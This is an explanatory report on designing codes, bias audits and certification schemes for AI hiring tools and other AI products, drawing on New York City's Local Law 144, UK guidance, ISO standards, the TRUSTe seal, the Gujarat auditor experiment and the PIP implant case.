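A performance requirement states how well the tool must do a defined task in a test. DSIT gives the example of an employer buying software to transcribe interviews. The supplier reports 97% accuracy for native English speakers. The employer's benchmark, based on human transcribers, is 90%. In a test with native and non-native speakers, the software achieves 95%, so the employer buys it.

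That test would not satisfy a carefully written code, because 95% is an average across all speakers. If native speakers produced four-fifths of the words and the software transcribed 97% of those correctly, its accuracy for everyone else was 87%, below the benchmark. The code should require the employer to meet the benchmark for each group separately.

Test results may also not hold for an employer's own applicants. In another of DSIT's examples, a ranking tool's performance falls by 20% during a pilot, and the supplier suspects that the employer labels its data differently. A performance requirement should therefore include a pilot with the employer's own data.

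An outcome requirement concerns what happens to real applicants, for instance whether women and men pass at similar rates. It is closest to the duty, but it can be tested only after the tool has rejected people, and a small employer may need months to collect enough data. Pass rates also depend on what share of the women and what share of the men who apply are qualified.

The warehouse code needs all of these. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which derives audit criteria from New York City's law on hiring tools, treats governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous test of outcomes. This makes sense because an assessor can't interpret pass rates without knowing which version of the tool produced them and who set the cut-off.

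### The same gap among 1,000 applicants and among 100

Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to a large warehouse company, and its tool passes 60 of the women and 120 of the men. A smaller company has a tenth as many applicants and the same pass rates.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Women who pass | 60 of 400 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Men who pass | 120 of 600 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
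| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z in a two-proportion test | About 2.0 | About 0.6 |
| How often chance would produce a gap at least this large | About 4% of the time | About 52% of the time |
| Extra women needed for a ratio of at least 0.8 | 4 | 1 |

The two-proportion test compares the gap with the variation expected by chance if both sexes were equally likely to pass. At the large company, 180 of 1,000 applicants (18%) passed, so z = 0.05 ÷ √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/400 + 1/600)), or about 2.02. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when z is at least 1.96.

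The large company should have to investigate. It should check its counts, find out which criteria lower women's scores, and ask whether the job needs those criteria. It should also look for another method that works as well and excludes fewer women. Until it has an answer, recruiters should read the rejected applications themselves. The code should set a deadline for the investigation and require a new test after any change to the tool.

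The code also has to specify the formula. A common variant of the test, which includes a "continuity correction", gives a z of about 1.93 for the same figures. A company free to choose its formula after seeing the results could avoid the investigation.

At the small company, the gap could easily be chance, but that doesn't show the tool is fair. If the tool really passes 15% of women and 20% of men, a test on 100 applicants would detect the difference only about one time in ten. Even a test on 1,000 applicants would detect it only about half the time.

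The small company should therefore record the result as inconclusive rather than as a pass. It should add figures from later hiring rounds, as long as the tool and type of job stay the same. Meanwhile, it can give the tool pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. It could also ask the provider for results from other employers, but should report those separately from its own.

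A very large employer can have the opposite problem. If its tool passes 19% of 40,000 women and 20% of 60,000 men, the ratio is 0.95, but z is about 3.9. At the men's rate, another 400 women would have passed. A check based only on the ratio would not detect this shortfall, so a significant z should lead to an investigation whatever the ratio.

### Why four-fifths does not settle the law

The 0.8 in the table comes from the US four-fifths guideline. Federal enforcement agencies have generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". The four-fifths guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines, which the White House is considering rescinding, so a code that uses 0.8 should state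 the number instead of referring to the guideline.

A ratio alone can't determine whether a practice is lawful, because that also depends on why the employer uses it. Suppose the 0.75 ratio arises because the tool requires a forklift licence, which fewer women have. If supervisors drive forklifts every day and have to start immediately, a US employer may be able to show that the requirement is job-related and necessary for the business. If supervisors never drive one, the employer will struggle to show this, even though the ratio is the same. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that a practice is lawful either, because a smaller gap can still be evidence of disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

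British and EU law have no four-fifths rule. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" and the employer can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU equality directives use a similar test but require the means to be appropriate and necessary. A court may consider statistics, but it must also judge the employer's reasons. In the US, UK and EU, a threshold in a code should therefore be used to trigger an investigation, not as proof that the employer has obeyed or broken the law.

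### What New York City makes employers measure

New York City has put a version of this test into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

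For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". For sex alone, the large warehouse company would publish ratios of 1 for men and 0.75 for women. It could keep using the tool because the law sets no minimum ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

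For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is one-ninth of men's.

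*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditing firm Eticas built software to run the required calculations. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report that this work exposed several problems with the law, including the reliability of the data and the choice of groups to include.

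Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months, and 83% of them lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people applied to the large warehouse company without stating their sex, and all of them were women. The women's pass rate could then be anywhere from 12% (60 of 500) to 32% (160 of 500), depending on how many of them passed, and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6. That assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge about their own similar calculation, but a code should still require employers to publish the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown and the range of possible ratios.

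The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if that employer uses a different cut-off from the others.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits published in the first six months.

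We can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations because one says that its recruiters give the score less weight. The students' study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". To prevent it, a code could cover every tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants, and require employers without an audit to explain why they don't need one.

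Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. Fines for one continuing violation are at most $547,500 a year, while an audit that shows a disparity could help applicants bring a much larger claim. The published audits may therefore show better results than average. Even so, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them, though never in a comparison by sex alone. This doesn't mean that half the tools were unlawful, because each audit can contain many ratios, and in a small group one or two decisions can move a ratio below 0.8.

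Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using such tools even without enforcement. It is unclear whether their applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the tools don't have to be audited.

In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led DCWP, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The State Comptroller found one likely reason for the small number of complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and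 Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditors' independence or the data they used. DCWP had therefore done little to check even the employers that had volunteered for scrutiny by posting an audit.

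DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement if the changes go ahead, but their firm sells audits under the law, so it benefits when employers take the law seriously.

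Since then, DCWP has gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. DCWP may now find more missing or faulty audits, but it still can't penalise an employer under Local Law 144 for an accurate audit with a very low ratio.

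### British guidance and recruiters' codes

The UK government relies on guidance and existing law. DSIT's guidance lists questions for employers to ask before buying a hiring tool, while choosing one, during a pilot and after launch. It covers disability and age as well as sex and race. In one of its examples, an audit shows that a screening tool may disadvantage disabled applicants, so the employer has people review their applications instead. In another, a supplier repeats its bias audit after an update, notices fewer female applicants and withdraws the update.

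Unlike Local Law 144, these examples show what to do with a bad result. But the guidance sets no thresholds, lets employers decide how often to repeat performance tests, and states that it offers no legal assurance. It was still the government's main answer two years later, when *Recruitment* (Lloyd, 2026), a minister's reply to a parliamentary question, cited it alongside data protection and equality law.

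Trade bodies helped with the guidance. One of them, the Association of Professional Staffing Companies (APSCo), reminded its members that the guidance was not law and promised them a ten-step plan. APSCo's *AI regulation plans unclear guidance needs refining* says that its sector's "number one ask" is for auditable standards from BSI, the British standards body, so at least some recruiters want something more testable than guidance.

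The World Employment Confederation (WEC), a global body for recruitment and staffing firms, adopted an AI code in March 2023. An article in the bulletin of ADAPT, an Italian labour research association, describes it as ten principles that members must apply. The confederation's *WEC adopts Code of Ethical Principles in the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the main principle as keeping the human element central. The UK's Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC) also has a code that binds all its members. Its principles cover general conduct, such as confidentiality and prompt payment.

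| Document | Who must follow it | What an assessor can check | What would make it more testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies in the city that use a covered tool | Whether a recent audit and notices exist, and whether the ratios are correct | A ratio or z that starts an investigation |
| DSIT guidance | Nobody | Whether an employer carried out the recommended audits, pilot and monitoring | Minimum frequencies and results for each type of tool |
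| World Employment Confederation code | Its members | Whether a member has adopted the principles | Evidence for each principle, such as a log of cases in which a recruiter overruled the tool |

The warehouse association could combine New York's published figures with DSIT's pilots and remedies in a single code, and make it binding on members, as the recruiters' codes are.

### Common drafting faults

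A hiring tool can do well on a metric and still breach the duty. Local Law 144 audits cover only race and sex, so a tool that marks applicants down for career gaps could exclude many disabled people without affecting the published ratios. Pass rates also leave out people who never applied. DSIT warns that advertising tools may show senior jobs mainly to men. If this happened with the warehouse company's advert, the few women who saw it and applied might pass at the same rate as men, and the audit would show no sex disparity. For each metric, the drafters should list the breaches it can't detect and add controls for them.

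Setting a single threshold for every use causes other problems. Suppose an early screening tool passes 90% of men and 75% of women. The ratio is 0.83, above four-fifths, but the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as it rejects men. The disadvantage can also compound when an employer uses several tools in a row. With three tools, each with a ratio of 0.85, women have about 61% of men's chance of getting through, although each tool passes the four-fifths test. The code should set a threshold for each stage and another for the whole process.

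Drafters may also accept paperwork in place of results. Local Law 144 lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on scores from a random-number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats women. They also found an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. All of these audits would satisfy a code that requires only "an annual bias audit". The warehouse code should require real scores from the named version of the tool, and its assessors should recalculate the pass rates from the employer's own records.

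## Designing a certificate that tells buyers something

Suppose a provider offers one of the warehouse companies a certified screening tool. The company wants to know whether the tool treats women fairly, but would rather not repeat all the tests itself. How much it can learn from the certificate depends on six choices the scheme owner made when writing the rules.

| Design choice | Tells the employer little | Tells the employer more |
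|---|---|---|
| What the scheme certifies | The provider's company | Version 4.2 of the tool, for ranking applicants for supervisory jobs |
| Criteria | The provider has a fairness policy | The gap between men's and women's pass rates stays within a published limit |
| Evidence | Documents that the provider selected | Tests that the assessor ran on data the provider had not seen |
| Who decides | The person who carried out the assessment | A reviewer who took no part in it |
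| Duration | Three years, whatever changes | One year, or until the provider changes the model |
| Public claims | "Certified fair AI" | The version, use, test date and results, in a public register |

### Certifying a company, a product or a person

The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations. A firm that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks its systems pose and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the firm may leave some out if it can justify doing so. Three other standards apply to the bodies that issue certificates.

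| Standard | Who follows it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems of any kind | Competent, impartial audits and a three-year cycle of checks |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The same bodies, when they audit AI management systems | Extra rules, for example on auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | An evaluation against the scheme's criteria, followed by a separate review and decision |

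Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors first read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready for the next stage, when they check whether staff follow the procedures in practice. They then return at least once a year, and the firm needs a full new audit every three years. An accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 to judge whether the certification body does this work properly. Firms can also get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from bodies that have no accreditation, so a buyer should check that an accredited body issued the firm's certificate.

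A firm can pass all of this and still sell a faulty tool. Suppose the provider names sex bias as a risk and decides that women's pass rate must be at least 0.7 times men's. It tests the tool every year, records a ratio of 0.75 and has a manager sign the result. The auditors correctly find that the firm kept to its own procedure and limit, but the warehouse code would require an investigation at that ratio. The provider may also have left the tool out of the part of the business it asked the auditors to examine.

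In product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, assessors examine the tool more directly, but the standard contains no tests for AI. The scheme owner has to supply them, so buyers have to read the scheme's criteria to find out how hard the tests were.

A scheme can also certify people, such as recruiters who have passed an exam on overseeing screening tools. This is useful because untrained people can cause harm even with a sound tool. Certifying recruiters does not help much, though, if the tool filters out good candidates before the recruiters see them.

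A product certificate is usually the most relevant kind for a buyer choosing a tool. A certificate for an organisation, such as the Joint Commission's certificate for American hospitals that use AI, is more useful for judging how a deployer behaves.

### Criteria and evidence

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, criticised early AI management standards for covering how firms make decisions but not whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. The working group wanted governments to set the objectives, because otherwise assessors would not know what to look for and buyers could not compare certificates. Some members worked for firms that sell audits and would gain from more certification, but this proposal would limit their own industry's discretion.

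Buyers can help choose the criteria because they know which faults would matter to them, though they may not know how to test for those faults. In the United States, the non-profit Digital Promise designed a certificate for school AI products with 39 district leaders, school staff and researchers (Digital Promise, *A new certification to empower informed AI product procurement*, 2025).

Good criteria are of little use if the assessor sees only what the provider chooses to show. The EDDS Institute, which works on the safety of educational technology, told the UK Parliament in written evidence that certification schemes in its field rely heavily on vendors' documents and policy statements, with little independent checking of how the systems behave. An assessor of a hiring tool should choose the job applications used to test it, keep them secret, and replace them regularly so that the provider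 cannot adjust the tool to pass.

Sampling limits what an assessor can find, even when everyone is honest. If a company has 50 AI systems, two of them faulty, and the auditor picks ten at random, there is a 64% chance that the sample contains neither faulty system. Testing a single product has similar limits. A chatbot for pupils that handles 300 harmful prompts correctly could still fail on 1% of such prompts, because a chatbot with that failure rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. If it received 10,000 similar prompts a year, it would fail on about 100 of them. Certificates should therefore state how many cases the assessor tested.

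ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 17065 require the certification body to give the final decision to someone who did not carry out the assessment. A reviewer who has never met the provider's staff will find it easier to refuse a certificate. But the certification body may still want to keep the provider as a client if the provider pays for the assessment.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

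Suppose 700 of the 1,000 screening tools on the market are sound, meaning they meet the warehouse code's requirements, and every provider applies for a certificate. Under either scheme in the table, assessors pass 90% of the sound tools. The strict scheme also passes 30% of the unsound tools, while the lax one passes 80%.

| | Strict scheme | Lax scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tools that pass | 630 | 630 |
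| Unsound tools that pass | 90 | 240 |
| Chance that a certified tool is sound | 630 of 720 (87.5%) | 630 of 870 (72%) |
| Chance that a rejected tool is sound | 70 of 280 (25%) | 70 of 130 (54%) |

A buyer who picked a tool at random would have a 70% chance of getting a sound one. The strict certificate raises this to 87.5%. The lax certificate raises it to only 72%, although its assessors recognise sound tools just as well.

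A certificate's value to buyers depends on how much more often sound tools pass than unsound ones. In the strict scheme they pass three times as often (90% against 30%), so a certificate triples the odds that a tool is sound, from 7:3 to 7:1. In the lax scheme it multiplies the odds by only 1.125. If only 30% of tools were sound, a tool with the strict certificate would have a 56% chance of being sound, and a sensible employer would run its own tests as well.

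Scheme owners seldom know these error rates, but they can estimate them by sending assessors tools with planted faults and counting how many pass. They should also publish the share of applicants that fail, though that figure is harder to interpret, because a low failure rate could mean lax assessors or good applicants.

### The TRUSTe seal

Every provider in the example applies, but in a voluntary scheme firms choose whether to apply, and bad firms may have more reason to want a badge. Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* with 2006 data on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal.

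Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with the safety ratings that a company called SiteAdvisor gave more than 500,000 websites. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited sites, downloaded programs to check them for spyware, and entered a different email address on each site to see which ones led to spam. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

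Certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. That comparison tested whether certified sites did worse because more of them were large commercial sites, which have more downloads and mailing lists and so more chances to fail. Sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor that checked applicants more thoroughly, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

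The study has some weaknesses. Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor, and TRUSTe certified privacy practices, not freedom from spam and spyware. A comparison at one point in time can't show that firms sought the seal to hide bad conduct. SiteAdvisor detected no problem on about 95% of the certified sites, but a visitor looking for a safe site would still have done better to choose one without the seal.

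Suppose that only 200 of the 700 sound screening tools and 200 of the 300 unsound ones apply. The lax scheme certifies 180 sound tools and 160 unsound ones, so a certified tool has a 53% chance of being sound, compared with 79% for an uncertified one. With the same applicants, the strict scheme certifies 180 sound tools and 60 unsound ones. A certified tool then has a 75% chance of being sound, compared with 68% for an uncertified one, so buyers still learn something from the certificate. A strict test can make up for a poor set of applicants, and it may also discourage some of them from applying.

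In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified sites every year but had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

### When the software changes after the test

AI products change far more often than most certificates come up for renewal. Suppose a certified screening tool has an 87.5% chance of being sound, and each quarterly update spoils 5% of the sound tools and repairs none of the others. The chance falls to 71% after one year and 47% after three. Uncertified tools would get worse too, so certified tools would still be more likely to be sound, but an employer who relied on the original figure would greatly overestimate that likelihood.

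A full assessment after every update would be slow and expensive, and could delay urgent security fixes. Germany's federal information security office, which shares the abbreviation BSI with the British standards body, has chosen instead to certify how a developer makes and checks updates. VATupdate's *BSI introduces process certification for faster ongoing compliance of secure software updates* (2026) reports that the certificate lasts three years, with annual audits, and that the developer need not recertify the software or notify the office after each update. The office planned to start with health apps in February 2026.

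This approach suits security patches, since good development practices make them safer and a delay can be dangerous. It suits changes to an AI model less well, because even a careful process can produce a model that ranks women lower than the last one did. For AI, the scheme should add tests of the product, chosen according to the type of update.

| Change | What the scheme should require |
|---|---|
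| A repair that leaves the model, its settings and its filters alone | A short automatic test and an entry in a log, which the assessor samples each year |
| A new or retrained model, or new instructions or filters | The full set of certification tests before release, with the results sent to the assessor |
| A new use or group of users, such as ranking applicants for driving jobs | A new assessment for that use |
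| A serious incident, or a failed check | Suspension of the certificate until the provider has found and fixed the cause |

Many AI products run on another company's model, which may change without the certificate holder doing anything. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group noted that auditors have no settled scheme of responsibilities for determining which company in the AI supply chain should answer for a claim. A certificate can solve part of this problem by naming the underlying model and its version, but the holder then needs a contract that guarantees notice of any change.

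Assessors should also buy or download certified products without notice and test them, because a provider can prepare for a scheduled visit. If a product fails, the certification body needs a response short of withdrawal. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows it to suspend a certificate, usually for no more than six months, and then to withdraw it or narrow its scope if the firm has not fixed the problem. During a suspension, the firm may not advertise the certificate. Buyers will notice only if the public register shows the change, and employers already using the tool should get a direct warning.

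### What the holder may say in public

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a firm from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any way that suggests the product has passed a test. Software rarely comes in packaging, so a scheme for AI should apply the same rule to product pages, app stores and sales presentations. The provider could write on its company page that an accredited body had certified its AI management system, but it could not put the mark next to the screening tool.

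The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits the filters that schools use to block harmful websites. Powell cautions in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that this accreditation is not a guarantee and covers filtering but not monitoring, which alerts staff to pupils who may be at risk. Schools in England have a legal duty to provide both. A school that noticed only the word "accredited" could buy a good filter and still fail in its duty to provide monitoring. The badge itself should therefore state what the assessor tested.

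### Current schemes for biometrics, age checks and media

In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI assurance schemes. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) lists them as high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. Buyers need to know which of these a provider used. In an interview, BSI describes aligning early with ISO/IEC 42001 and testing algorithms and datasets as two different ways for a firm to reduce risk.

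When BSI assesses a biometric system, it examines the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and supporting evidence, according to its *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* page. The page describes independent assessment as required for these systems, but providers that fully apply the relevant European standards will be able to assess themselves.

Age assurance systems check or estimate a user's age, for instance from a photograph of their face. The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 gives a framework for them. In September 2026 the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British certification body, published requirements for assessing systems against that standard (McConvey 2026, *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard*). A framework needs such requirements because two assessors might otherwise test different things. The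 most useful figure for a website that must exclude children is how many 17-year-olds the system accepts as adults, which an average across all ages could hide.

The scheme for media certifies organisations. ABC, which audits the circulation of British magazines and newspapers, announced it on 29 October 2026 with AAM, its North American counterpart. It is meant to help media and advertising organisations show consumers, advertisers and regulators that they use AI responsibly. Advertisers already rely on the two bodies for circulation figures, which an auditor can check. Responsible use of AI is harder to verify, so the certificate's value will depend on how specific the criteria are.

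| Scheme | What it examines | What a buyer should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, high-risk biometrics | A system's documentation and the provider's quality management | Has the provider changed the system since? |
| BSI, language models | How a model performs | Do the tests resemble my use? |
| BSI, product risk management | How a provider manages a product's risks | Did the product itself pass any tests? |
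| ACCS, age assurance | A system for checking or estimating age | How often does it misjudge users just under the age limit? |
| ABC and AAM, media | An organisation's AI practices | Who checks the articles or adverts that its AI produces? |
| English school scheme (proposed) | The safety of products for schools | Do pupils learn more with it? |

### The proposed certificate for school AI in England

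England's Department for Education is consulting on a certification scheme for the safety of educational technology and AI products. The consultation runs from 10 November 2026 to 4 February 2027. The plans cover AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special educational needs and the software schools use to keep records (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). The department would run the scheme itself and might legally require companies to take part if too few join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026).

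The department's product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), could supply many of the criteria for AI. The department first published them in January 2025 and added to them a year later. An assessor could test some of them directly. For example, a product for pupils should by default offer hints before answers and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt, so the assessor could pose as a pupil and ask for the answer to a homework question. The product must also filter harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and when the user misspells words. Before a school can activate the product, the supplier must confirm the contact details of the member of staff responsible for child protection.

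Other requirements in *Generative AI* are too vague to test. Suppliers must "sufficiently test new versions or models" before release and offer "robust" protection against users who try to get round the safeguards. Neither phrase specifies how many attempts an assessor should make or how many may succeed. Before using these standards for certification, the department would have to specify the tests and the pass marks, which could differ between a tutor for six-year-olds and one for sixth-formers.

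The standards are clearer about who is responsible. Only the company that built the underlying model can meet some of the requirements, but the supplier that deals with the school has to make sure it does. Suppliers should also state the age of the pupils, the subject and the intended uses, and review this statement whenever they add a feature. The department could print it on the certificate, so that a school would see that an AI tutor certified for teenagers had not passed any test for younger children.

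A safety badge would not show that a product teaches well, although the standards call for suppliers to support their claims with evidence. Schools will need other evidence about learning, and the badge should be clearly labelled as covering only safety.

Carrying out the threat to make the scheme compulsory would deal with the problem Edelman found. While the scheme is voluntary, the department can't be sure that the better suppliers will be the ones to apply. If every supplier had to pass before selling to schools, none could sell an unsafe product by skipping the test. But a weak test would then do more harm, because every product on sale would carry the badge and schools could no longer use it to choose between them.

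## Keeping auditors independent of those who pay them

The provider of a screening tool usually chooses its own certification body and pays the fee. If that body fails the tool, the provider can hire a different one next time. The risk of losing clients gives certification bodies a reason to overlook faults.

Suppose the assessor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the provider and expects to keep the work for five years if it passes the tool. Failing the tool would cost it $50,000. If a false pass has a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to make honesty the cheaper choice. With a 20% chance, it would have to exceed $250,000. If the provider had no say in who assessed it, the assessor would have no future fees to protect. This calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation, which keep many assessors honest.

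### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing figures.

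The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reformed system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
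- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures were closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors typically reported a figure just below the limit, which was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

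Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. The improvement came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings in the comparison group increased the estimate, and the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

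The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator often threatened to close the worst offenders or cut off their electricity. Honest reports would probably achieve less under New York City's hiring law, which sets no minimum audit result.

The experiment cannot show which of the reforms mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. For example, auditors given a higher fee but no repeat checks could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers could rule out that the reformed system simply attracted better auditors, because audit firms working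 under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the reformed one.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, although about 30% did not. But an AI provider in a voluntary scheme can leave if it dislikes the assessor it is given, or move to a more lenient scheme. Assigning auditors at random is therefore easier to introduce where the law requires an audit.

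### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Providers can't shop for a lenient assessor | Someone has to run it and match assessors' skills to products |
| Pooled fees | The provider can't withhold payment over a bad report | A levy, and a body to collect and distribute it |
| Fixed pay | Assessors can't win work by offering a cheap, superficial test | Hard products need a higher rate, or assessors will skip tests |
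| Rotation | No assessor relies on one client for long | Each new assessor has to learn how the product works |
| Repeat checks | A false pass is more likely to come to light | Repeating one assessment in five adds about a fifth to the bill |
| Ban on consulting | Assessors don't judge their own advice or protect a bigger contract | Assessors lose income, and providers lose well-informed advisers |
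| Liability | Assessors pay for harm caused by their carelessness | Insurance and long lawsuits, which may drive out small assessors |
| Public register | Buyers can identify assessors and report misconduct | Staff to run it and investigate complaints |

Rotation is a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, but an auditor with a reputation for leniency could move on to the next one. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002. Congress did not adopt it, but did restrict the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

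Repeat checks by a second assessor are probably the most useful addition to an AI scheme, because they can work even if the provider still chooses the first assessor. The second assessor would need the same version of the tool and the same test data. It should also answer to the scheme owner or the regulator, or it would have the same conflict of interest as the first.

### The PIP breast implants

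Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million faulty breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. More than 18,000 French women had theirs removed. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, inspected its premises 13 times from 1997 to 2010 and never reported a breach.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes what TÜV missed. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a gel that TÜV had not approved. PIP deleted its purchases of this gel from its database but did not falsify its records of the approved gel. In 2004 it bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and did not act on the discrepancy.

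The court agreed that this was an obvious warning sign and that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. TÜV should have visited without notice. This would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland disagrees, arguing in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with extensive paperwork and that its role was to verify procedures, not test implants. The criminal courts did find that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud, but a defrauded assessor can still be at fault for ignoring a discrepancy in records it was supposed to check.

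EU law gave TÜV some support. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation.

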